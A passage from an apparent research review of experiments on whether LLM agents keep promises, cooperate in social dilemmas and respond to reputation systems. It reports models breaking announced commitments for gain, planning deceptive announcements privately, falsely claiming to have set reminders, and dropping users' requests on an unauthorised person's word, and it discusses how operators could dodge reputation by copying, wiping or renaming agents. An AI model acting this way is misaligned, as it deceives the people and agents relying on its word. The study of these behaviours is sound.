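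This explanation also has a weakness, because the students met a new partner in every round and so could not see how an agent responded to their treatment of it. They could learn only how agents of that kind generally behaved, and the fair agents kept 90 per cent of their agreements although people broke more than half. A student who cheated a fair agent would usually get the full 80 points. Fear of retaliation can therefore hardly have kept people honest, and the wording of the messages may have mattered more than the rare breaches.

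A better test would include an agent that cooperates conditionally and never lies. If it distrusted a partner, it would refuse to promise cooperation and then defect openly. Wang and colleagues had no such agent, because the only agents that always kept their word were also told to look after their partners. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same fair persona and tell one group to withhold any promise it might not keep. If people cooperated equally with both groups, the broken promises would have contributed nothing to cooperation.

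### The case for strict honesty

Strict honesty makes a broken promise more informative. Suppose that one agent in five is a promise-breaker. If the others never break their word on purpose, any deliberate breach identifies a promise-breaker. Now suppose that the others break promises as often as the fair agents did, and promise-breakers do so as often as the selfish agents did. The probability that an agent that has just broken a promise is a promise-breaker is then

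(0.2 × 0.717)/(0.2 × 0.717 + 0.8 × 0.096) ≈ 0.65.

Refusing to deal with such agents would be wrong about a third of the time, but giving them another chance would usually mean trusting a promise-breaker. The Diplomacy agent that kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements could easily go unnoticed in a population where everybody lapsed occasionally.

An agent that may break a promise when it distrusts its partner must also judge its partners well. If it wrongly suspects an honest partner and defects, the partner sees an unprovoked breach and may retaliate, and the two can end up in a feud like Bill and Rose's. Copies of one AI model would tend to misjudge the same partners and tell the same small lies.

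An honest agent does not have to be generous to everyone. It can refuse an agreement, make its promise conditional on what the partner does, or say openly that it will stop cooperating after a breach. It can also forgive accidents, including broken promises that turned out to be impossible to keep.

A strictly honest agent makes only the agreements it intends to keep, so it will reach fewer of them. In the experiment, the reduction would have been modest. Fair agents agreed to cooperate in 87.5 per cent of rounds and broke 9.6 per cent of those agreements. Without the agreements they broke, they would still have agreed in about 79 per cent of rounds, slightly more often than people did with one another. This estimate assumes the agents could have known, while they were still talking, that they were going to defect. GPT-4 made its choice only after the last message, when it was instructed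 to consider whether to trust its partner. To avoid making promises it would later break, it would have had to consider that before it promised.

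## Whether today's AI agents keep their word

The GPT-4 agents in the Chinese experiment had personas that told them what to care about, and how often they broke their agreements depended on those personas. Other researchers have since tested newer models without personas. They explain the rules of a game, tell the model to earn as much as it can, and check whether it does what it said it would.

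### Nine models with ready-made announcements

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. In the prompt, they told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and the model then chose its action in private. They asked each model five times about every distinct combination of announcements and used its most common choice.

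In one of the games, three diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if they all order the cheap dish, but only $2 ahead if they all order the expensive one. A diner who announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one gets $5 more in enjoyment and pays $2 more, but each of the other two also pays $2 more.

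On average, the models acted against their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate was 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and between 54 and 67 per cent for the other seven. Group size made almost no difference to the rate.

### Who gains from a breach

Shi and colleagues classify a breach by how it affects the agent and the group, assuming that everyone else does as announced. In their fishing game, three people can each catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose you have announced two fish and the others have announced four each. If you all keep your word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. Taking one fish instead is a win-win breach, because it saves the lake and you get a fish. Taking none is an altruistic breach, because it saves the lake for the others but you gain nothing.

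If you had announced one fish, the total would have been exactly nine, and taking a second would have ruined everyone, including you. Shi and colleagues call breaking your word in this way a sabotaging breach. In a selfish breach, the agent gains at the group's expense, as when the diner switches to the expensive dish.

| Kind of breach | Agent's own payoff | Group | How often models committed it when they could |
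|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Rises | No worse off | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Rises | Worse off | 38.4% |
| **Altruistic** | Does not rise | Better off | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | Does not rise | No better off | 19.3% |

In games with only two possible actions, the models took more than 70 per cent of their opportunities to gain by breaking an announcement.

Some models ignored their announcements more completely than the averages suggest. In the restaurant cases, GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, which had the higher payoff. It had announced the cheap dish in exactly half of the cases, and broke its word in all of those. In a public goods game, it broke about five announcements in six, which is the rate for a player that always keeps all its tokens and is honest only when it has announced that it will. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke fewer than half of its announcements in that game,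 and Qwen3-30B broke none. Qwen3-30B was also the least consistent model, giving the same answer all five times in only 22 per cent of cases, so its low overall rate of broken announcements may partly reflect poor calculation. However, a model needs little calculation to see that keeping its tokens gives it a higher payoff.

Some win-win breaches are harmless. Few people would call you a cheat if you said you would take two fish from a lake but took only one to save it. Other breaches are harmless only if nobody else does the same. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers, in which case volunteers get nothing and the rest get $1 each. If three players have all said they will volunteer, any one of them can back out and collect $1 without hurting the others. In groups of three, GPT-5-mini backed out whenever another player had said they would volunteer.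 Three copies of GPT-5-mini that had all said they would volunteer would therefore all back out, and each would lose $5.

### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 breaches. In 54 per cent of breaches, the explanation left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The share was 89 per cent for GPT-5-nano and 21 per cent for Qwen3-235B, and it exceeded half in only four of the nine models. These counts only modestly support their conclusion that most models broke promises without stating any awareness of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, announced that it would catch no fish, then took five and pointed out that nothing in the rules enforced announcements. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model that didn't mention its promise may still have been aware of it.

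The researchers chose the models' announcements, so the models had not really promised anything. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to abandon an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own too. That may not follow, since Charness and Dufwenberg found that people treat a ready-made promise as less binding than one they write themselves.

The models may also have treated an announcement as a legitimate bluff, as in a card game, because they were told to maximise the payout. But businesses will often give their agents such goals, and a disposition to keep promises would be of little use if those goals overrode it.

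### Promises the models made themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, heard their announcements and then chose. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each other agent, and it received those ratings before writing its next plan. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

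When all five agents ran on the same model, the breach rate depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke it 62 per cent of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke its word 15 per cent of the time in the effort game and 97 per cent in the restaurant game. Llama's rate was 10 per cent in the lake game and 99 per cent in a game about visiting a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the players go. None of the three behaved as if it had a settled disposition to keep promises, and testing Claude only in the effort game would have given a very misleading picture of it.

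How often agents break their word is also a poor guide to how well a group cooperates. In the restaurant, GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played a dining game together, about 90 per cent of them announced the cheap dish in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned $2 each. Each could have earned another dollar if they had used that trust to agree on the cheap dish. Reliable announcements help agents cooperate only if the agents announce that they will cooperate.

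A Llama agent playing with four Claude agents averaged $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, but they ordered the expensive one. Among GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent averaged $0.82 and the others $2.37. Both gaps lasted all ten rounds. A promise-keeper that cannot recognise promise-breakers loses out in a similar way, although the Llama agent was often dishonest itself.

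In the games with the most breaches, more than 90 per cent of the breaches appeared beforehand in the agent's private plan. The agent wrote that it would announce one action and take another, then did so. These breaches look more deliberate than the silent ones in the earlier experiment. However, the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, and a later prompt asked for its "ACTUAL" action. Both prompts hinted that the agent's words and actions might differ. The models also wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reflect how they made their choices.

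### Willing but unable

An agent can intend to keep a promise but have no way to do so. Suppose you ask a chatbot to remind you to pay the rent tomorrow morning, and it answers, "Sure, I'll remind you at nine." If the chatbot runs only when you write to it, no reminder will come at nine. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out.

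In one study, four small models that anyone can download and run received 293 requests from users who wanted reminders, news of events, calls from staff, later deliveries, or a preference remembered for next time. In the barest version of the test, the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, and they failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7 per cent.

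The figure depends partly on the choice of requests. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of them from templates, because real chat logs contained hardly any such requests. The models failed on 52 per cent of the template requests but on only 26 per cent of those from commands to voice assistants. The automated checker also counted some acceptable replies as failures, but at least 31.5 per cent of replies failed even if every doubtful case counts in the models' favour.

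The larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies, usually because it said it could not do what the user wanted. It also judged the replies, including its own.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool cut their failure rate to 14.8 per cent. They still didn't use the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for more details. The agent could have kept these promises by using the tool.

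Kaarel's honourable AI could promise only what it knew it would do. An everyday agent would therefore need to check, before agreeing to a task, that it can do the task and will still be running to do it. An agent that never made these checks would let people down as much as a dishonest one would, even if it always tried to keep its word.

### Remembering a promise and whom it is owed to

An agent also has to remember what it promised and notice when to act on it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated office chat. Alice asks the shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Other people then send messages, and eventually the agenda is finalized. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves so that every model started from the same words.

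Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out 64 per cent of the promises that nobody had cancelled, GPT-6 Luna 36 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 17 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B 8 per cent. In one of the six kinds of task, the request omitted the text the agent was supposed to post, and several models asked for it instead of acting. This could explain all of Sol's failures, but not Llama's rate.

If Alice cancels her request, the agent should no longer book the room. Qwen3.5-9B booked it anyway in 69 per cent of runs. Typically it acknowledged the cancellation and then, a few messages later, acted as if it had never received one.

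Larger models seldom made that mistake, but they let people without the authority to do so cancel a promise. When a colleague with no authority over Alice's request told the agent not to bother, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89 per cent, mostly without asking her. To Alice, this is much the same as a broken promise. The agent had no selfish reason to let her down, but it did not act as if only Alice, or someone she had chosen, could release it from the promise.

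These failures show that a disposition to keep promises is harder to build than the specification "Do what you agreed to do" suggests, because the agent must also keep track of what it has agreed to, whom it owes, and whether that person still wants it done. They do not count against the theory that such a disposition is enough to sustain cooperation, because the theory assumes agents that reliably keep their agreements.

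### Models that reason first

Better reasoning might help an agent keep track of its promises, but it might also help it find reasons to break them. Two studies from 2025, neither of which involved promises, compared models that answer directly with models trained to reason at length first. Both found that the reasoning models usually cooperated less.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) ran each model 100 times in single games. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

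| Model without reasoning, then with it | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, o1** | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking** | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, R1** | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking** | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the gap between them. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which may have pushed it towards defecting. Claude's cooperation declined only slightly, which shows that a model can reason first and still cooperate.

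In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents finished with an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents with 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds without talking. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or one without rewards and punishments. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, while the other three models without special training in reasoning contributed about 14. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning setting went up, from 9.3 tokens on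 low to 12.6 on high, though its contributions on high varied widely.

These models are old, and the contrast may have changed. In CoopEval, newer models defected almost every time when there was no enforcement mechanism, whether or not they reasoned first. However, the researchers had told them to maximise their points.

Promise-keeping gives an agent no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if it has made no promise, so low cooperation in these games does not show that a model would break its word. It does suggest that some models had been cooperating out of habit and stopped when they examined the payoffs closely. A disposition to keep promises would have to withstand the same scrutiny. In the office chat, turning on reasoning made the smaller models less likely to carry out a cancelled promise and more likely to drop a promise because the wrong person had told them to. Using a larger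 model had much the same effect.

### What instructions can change

Instructions much narrower than a persona can help agents keep their promises. Wei and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt, telling the agent who could cancel a request and instructing it to check with the requester if anyone else tried. GPT-6.1 Sol then handled 81 per cent of cases correctly, up from 50 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 35 to 63 per cent. The researchers refined their prompts on two kinds of task and measured these results on six others, so the improvement carried over to new tasks, at least within the same office.

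The paragraph did not help agents that lost track of their promises. GPT-6 Luna carried out 49 per cent of cancelled promises with the paragraph and 21 per cent without it. When the agent also kept a written list of its commitments and updated it as messages arrived, the share of cases it handled correctly rose from 49 to 83 per cent.

Tang and colleagues compared three remedies for empty promises. The first was to tell small models that they could not act after the conversation, which cut failures from 45.9 to 25 per cent when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, similar information made no difference. The second was to give direct orders, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. This cut failures by about 41 percentage points without tools, but with a scheduler it also added about 9 points to the rate at which the models refused requests they could have met.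 The third was to check each reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. This cut failures by about 43 points without tools and 13 with a scheduler, and caused fewer needless refusals than the direct orders. But the rewrite only withdraws the promise, so the user still gets no reminder.

Instructions can also make an agent less cooperative. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o to write cooperative and aggressive strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in virtually every round, while the aggressive ones did so in 30 per cent of rounds. When the researchers presented the game as a story about scientists deciding whether to share findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. It stopped refusing when they changed the scientists to commercial engineers,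 although the payoffs were the same.

None of these experiments trained a model to keep promises. Researchers could find out whether such training produces a real disposition by training a model on promises in some games and testing it in others, where it makes its own promises and is told to earn as much as possible. The tests would need to vary the story as well as the payoffs, since a model that keeps its word in a story about scientists might not do so in one about engineers.

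## Whether reputation and reciprocity work among AI agents

An agent that isn't reliably disposed to keep its promises might still keep them if other agents would hear that it had broken one and refuse to deal with it. Human groups rely on reputation in this way, and on reciprocity, where partners repay good and bad treatment. Either could fail among LLM agents, which may not remember earlier dealings or know which agent they are dealing with.

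Direct reciprocity requires a record of only one partner. In CoopEval, models that met the same partner repeatedly averaged 1.77 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns 2. But models may be bad at restoring cooperation once it breaks down. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which LLM agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal. Indirect reciprocity is harder because it also requires reliable records of strangers.

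### The donor game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donor game. Players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. The recipient cannot repay the donor, so a selfish donor will give only if giving makes other players more likely to help it later. If two players decide at the same time whether to give to each other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and one point added to every payoff, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which makes this the same choice Bill and Rose faced over their caps.

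Donors can protect themselves by giving only to players who have usually given to others. According to Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, this rule keeps out free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. For Bill and Rose, *q* would have to be above one half. But players who give to everyone do equally well when there are no free riders, and if they take over, free riders can return. More stable rules therefore excuse players who refuse to give to a known free rider, as the rule of good standing in CoopEval did.

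### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether LLM agents would develop rules like these on their own. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units of a resource. Donors chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice. A donor saw what share of its resource the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

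After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own. The researchers ran ten generations, five times for each model. They compare the process to users replacing agents that do badly.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose populations tended to grow richer over the generations, and two of its five did not. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved and then collapsed, while all five GPT-4o populations declined. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) charted the populations' average wealth on scales that ran to about 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If every donor had given everything, the average would have been 30,720. Gifts double in value and recipients can pass them on, so the differences in wealth exaggerate the differences in generosity.

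Success seemed to depend a good deal on how generous the first generation was. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave an average of 50 to 54 per cent of what they had, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to show what that minimum is. When donors had less information, seeing only the recipient's own last gift, Claude's agents improved less and Gemini's gains disappeared.

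In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. Claude's agents punished in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer than without the option. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's punished in 1.65 per cent, with little effect on their wealth. Claude's result resembles that of Rockenbach and Milinski's experiment, in which people seldom punished but did better when they could. However, Claude's runs varied so widely that the gain could be due to chance.

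It is also unclear whether selection made Claude's agents more generous. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. A model that tends to write generous strategies could produce increasingly generous populations even if the survivors were picked at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes this weakness and describes a different experiment with a comparison without selection.

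All three models are long out of date. The closest study to a repeat, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three other social dilemmas, including a public goods game. When successful strategies spread by imitation, large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups sustained some cooperation in two of them. These results are discouraging, but they don't show how newer models would play the donor game.

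### Gossip that carries a judgement

In ALIGN, a system presented in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents reported on each other's behavior, whereas the experimenters supplied every agent's record in the donor game above. No two agents met twice. A donor could give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5, and only those two saw what the donor did. The recipient then sent everyone a message about it in one of five tones: praise, neutral report, mockery, complaint or criticism. Before each choice, an agent reviewed the messages and its own experience and considered how to serve its long-term interests.

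Suppose donors give only to agents that nobody has truthfully reported for refusing. Selfish agents then do best by giving if a point in the next round is worth at least *c*/*b* of a point now, which is one fifth in this game. Zhu and colleagues set this value at 0.99, well above the threshold. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the gossip and refuse. The table shows how often agents gave.

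| Model | Without gossip | With gossip | To an agent that always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 31% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 12% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning** | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 19% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 6% |

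The improvement was large for every model, although results for Kimi, Qwen and Gemini varied a lot between the five runs. The runs were also short, with each agent acting as donor about four times.

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models in the table as reasoning models. When the game had a known last round, these models mostly did not give, even with gossip, while some of the others kept giving although it no longer benefited them. This qualifies the earlier finding that reasoning makes models less cooperative, since models that reason may cooperate readily when it benefits them. The agents' prompts helped with this reasoning by explaining how to look for an equilibrium. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini cooperated just as well without the explanation, but Llama and Kimi did worse.

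The last column of the table comes from a test with a hostile newcomer, an agent that always refused to cooperate and never gossiped. The reasoning models criticised it in 92 per cent of encounters, and all eight models gave to it much less often than to one another. But in a second game, three of the four models without reasoning helped it at least as often as the other agents. DeepSeek without reasoning cooperated with it every time, but with the others only 68 per cent of the time. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) similarly warns that current LLMs tend to forgive too much when they judge reputations, and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

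This newcomer was easy to catch. A more capable one might cooperate until refusing was especially profitable, like DeepMind's Diplomacy agent, or spread lies about honest agents. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation survived even though agents sometimes praised a donor that had refused or criticised one that had given. But occasional false reports do less damage than a campaign of them would.

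The researchers also let donors describe their own conduct and lie about it. DeepSeek with reasoning always told the truth, and o4-mini did so 97 per cent of the time. Their explanations mention that the recipient's gossip would lead to punishment later. These agents were honest because they expected to lose more by lying than they would gain. A promise-keeper would be honest without the threat of gossip, but it would do no better here than agents that valued their future payoffs.

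### Keeping an opinion of each partner

Ren and colleagues built a reputation system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in a sentence or two and scores it from −1 to 1. It also describes and scores its own reputation as it thinks others see it. It can gossip, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for later rounds.

The main experiments used 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some self-interested and others more concerned with the group. They played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and played an investment game. In the investment game, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds. The proposal was an unenforced promise, because if the investor accepted it, the trustee could either keep to it or take more. The table gives cooperation rates averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

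| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Without gossip** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Without written reputations** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip made little difference once agents kept opinions of the partners they had met. The agents in these experiments did not keep meeting strangers, as the agents in ALIGN did, and they could drop a bad partner after one meeting. Cooperating agents gradually formed clusters and cut their links with defectors. The main experiments had no hostile newcomer, so they show only that the group could isolate defectors present from the start.

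About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive. This may explain why gossip added so little, since agents who hear praise for a good partner get no warning about a bad one.

In the investment experiment, agents that mostly failed to cooperate without a reputation system kept nearly all their agreements with one. They may have kept them to protect their reputations, or because writing about their reputations reminded them to behave well. A version of the experiment in which agents wrote down opinions that nobody could act on would help separate these explanations.

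### Why reputation did badly in CoopEval

Reputation was the least effective mechanism in CoopEval, perhaps because raw histories were hard for the models to interpret and the models had no shared standard for which acts were bad. An agent that defected twice may be a cheat or may have been refusing to help cheats, and even with a complete history, other agents have to work out which.

RepuNet supports this explanation. Agents without written reputations remembered their own dealings and heard gossip, but they cooperated far less than agents that had turned the same information into an opinion. Zhu and colleagues tested the point more directly by replacing gossip with a signal of 0 or 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the signals, cooperation fell sharply for most models. Cooperation was higher when the agents knew that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, though several models still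 cooperated less than with full gossip.

Vallinder and Hughes's agents did better with more history, an apparent exception, but they saw only a single short chain of gifts, and new agents inherited strategies for using it. One late Claude strategy weighted the recipient's last gift at 76 per cent, the gift before it in the chain at 19 per cent and the one before that at 5 per cent. Such strategies may have served as a shared norm. Vallinder and Hughes also say that the models they tried could not use full histories.

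Different incentives could also explain part of the gap. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cheats gains one point and can expect to lose four if everyone then shuns it. In ALIGN, a donor that refuses saves one point and loses about 200 if everyone then refuses it. An agent in ALIGN could therefore badly misjudge how others will react and still conclude that it should give. To separate the two causes, someone would have to keep CoopEval's payoffs and tell every player the same rule for who is in good standing.

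### What a name stands for

All of these experiments gave each agent a name and kept the same model behind it throughout. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that nobody can count on this outside the laboratory. Reputation works on people partly because each person has one body and cannot easily become somebody else. An LLM agent combines a model, instructions, tools and stored memories, and its operator can change any of them. Hu and colleagues say that RepuNet succeeded under conditions that removed this problem.

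Suppose an agent called Porter has delivered 1,000 orders and earned an excellent rating. Its owner could run 1,000 copies of Porter at once, all under that rating. If each copy took payment and delivered nothing, they could cheat 1,000 buyers before the first complaint appeared. If a marketplace blocked one copy, the others could keep trading. Someone else could also train an imitation on Porter's answers and profit from the resemblance.

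The owner could instead delete Porter's memory. Porter would then have no record of cheating anyone and could not learn from being shunned. Hu and colleagues point out that a model's weights, the numbers set in training, do not change while it is in use. If Porter's instructions say that it has been punished, it may write something contrite, but it will lose that information when the instructions are removed.

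After an agent's underlying model is swapped, its rating still describes how the old model behaved. If Porter's owner switches to a cheaper model that breaks more promises, buyers still see the 1,000 good deliveries. This can happen without any dishonesty, because companies that provide models often update them without telling anyone. A rating can also be unfairly low, if an owner replaces a cheating model with a reliable one that inherits its bad rating.

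The easiest way to escape a bad rating is to take a new name. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat that can do this without penalty and keep finding trusting partners gets 3 in every round, while honest agents get 2. Its partners could refuse to cooperate with newcomers for two rounds. The cheat would then get 3, 1, 1, repeating, which averages about 1.67, and honest agents would do better as long as the chance of another round was above about 0.62. One round of refusal would not be enough, because the cheat would still average 2, the same as an honest agent, and would get its 3 first. But honest newcomers have to go through the same two bad rounds. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that when newcomers can enter freely, no arrangement does better than making them go through a period like this.

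| What the owner does | What happens to the rating | Whom a penalty can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies the agent** | Every copy can trade on it | The blocked copy, or the owner if the copies are traceable |
| **Deletes its memory** | Buyers still have it, but the agent has forgotten why | The owner, who loses trade |
| **Swaps the model** | It describes a model that has gone | The owner, and perhaps an innocent new model |
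| **Takes a new name** | It disappears | Nobody, unless the name cost something or identifies the owner |

The experiments give some reason to doubt Hu and colleagues' further claim that reputation also requires someone who finds a bad name painful. ALIGN's agents protected their reputations because they had a goal and could work out that a bad name would hinder it. A penalty can also work without changing the agent, if buyers avoid the agent and its owner replaces it with a better one. In both cases, though, the bad name has to stay attached to something the agent or its owner cannot easily abandon.

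### Identifiers, deposits and owners

Several proposals try to supply that attachment. One would give each agent a permanent identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, linked to its safety certificates, its incident history and whoever deployed it. Hu and colleagues object that an operator can replace an agent's model and keep the number, whereas an aircraft is hard to alter without leaving traces. A stricter identifier would also record the agent's model, instructions, tools and memory in verifiable form, and the agent's rating would reset whenever any of them changed. But if every new memory counted as a change, no agent could build up a rating. Someone has to decide which changes should reset the rating, and Hu and colleagues leave that question open.

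A deposit works even if the agent behind the name has changed. A deposit of just over one point would deter a single defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it has to be far larger if the agent can cheat many partners before anyone reports it. A thousand copies of Porter under one name could gain 1,000 points between them. An agent could also collect good ratings on thousands of tiny orders and then cheat on a very big one. The deposit must exceed the most an agent could take before the market reacted, and honest owners would have to tie up the same amount. Hu and colleagues accept that a large enough deposit could make new names unprofitable, but they regard this as economic regulation, not reputation.

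The third reply is to hold the owner liable. The owner cannot escape liability by copying, resetting or renaming an agent, provided that a court can trace the agent to a person or firm. The owner has a lasting identity, money to lose and a reason to choose agents that keep their word. Hu and colleagues agree that this can work for many of today's services, but they expect it to become harder as agents hire other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may have had little control over what happened. It fails for an agent that has no owner and pays for its own computing. One proposal they discuss would require AI agents to act through a kind of corporation with human owners, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

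These replies answer much of the objection by attaching reputation to the agent's owner instead of the agent. Whether the agent itself cares what others think then matters less. If the owner loses money for every breach, the wish to make money can discourage breaches as concern for reputation does in people.

A disposition to keep promises is less vulnerable to some of these changes. If training has put it into a model's weights, a copy will have it too, and so will an agent with a new name or an empty memory. The agent may forget a particular promise, but it will keep the next one. However, a new model may lack the disposition, and new instructions may override it, so buyers still need to know which model and instructions an agent is using.

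### Copies and similar agents

Copying may undermine reputation, but it could also make cooperation possible without reputation. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. You expect your partner to make the same choice as you with probability *s*, and otherwise to defect. If you cooperate, you expect 2*s* points. If you defect, your partner defects too, and you get 1. Cooperating therefore looks better when *s* is above one half.

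Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Evidential decision theorists count your own choice as evidence of what your partner will do. Causal decision theorists ignore the connection because your choice doesn't affect your partner's, so they recommend defecting even against an exact copy of yourself.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar they were to their partner. When the prompt included no information about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100. Their switch to full cooperation came somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

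The other three were less predictable. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, treating its partner as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect. GPT-4o chose partly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100. This drop disappeared when the prompt named a test that the score supposedly came from.

Despite the title, the models did not seem to favour their own kind out of sympathy. An LLM sorted their written reasons and found that the models mentioned their own payoff at every level of similarity and hardly ever mentioned the common good. As the similarity scores rose, the models argued in up to 96 per cent of their explanations that similar agents will choose alike.

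That argument depends on the score being a good guide to behaviour. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 recognised this, yet they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A promise-breaker could exploit such models by displaying a false score.

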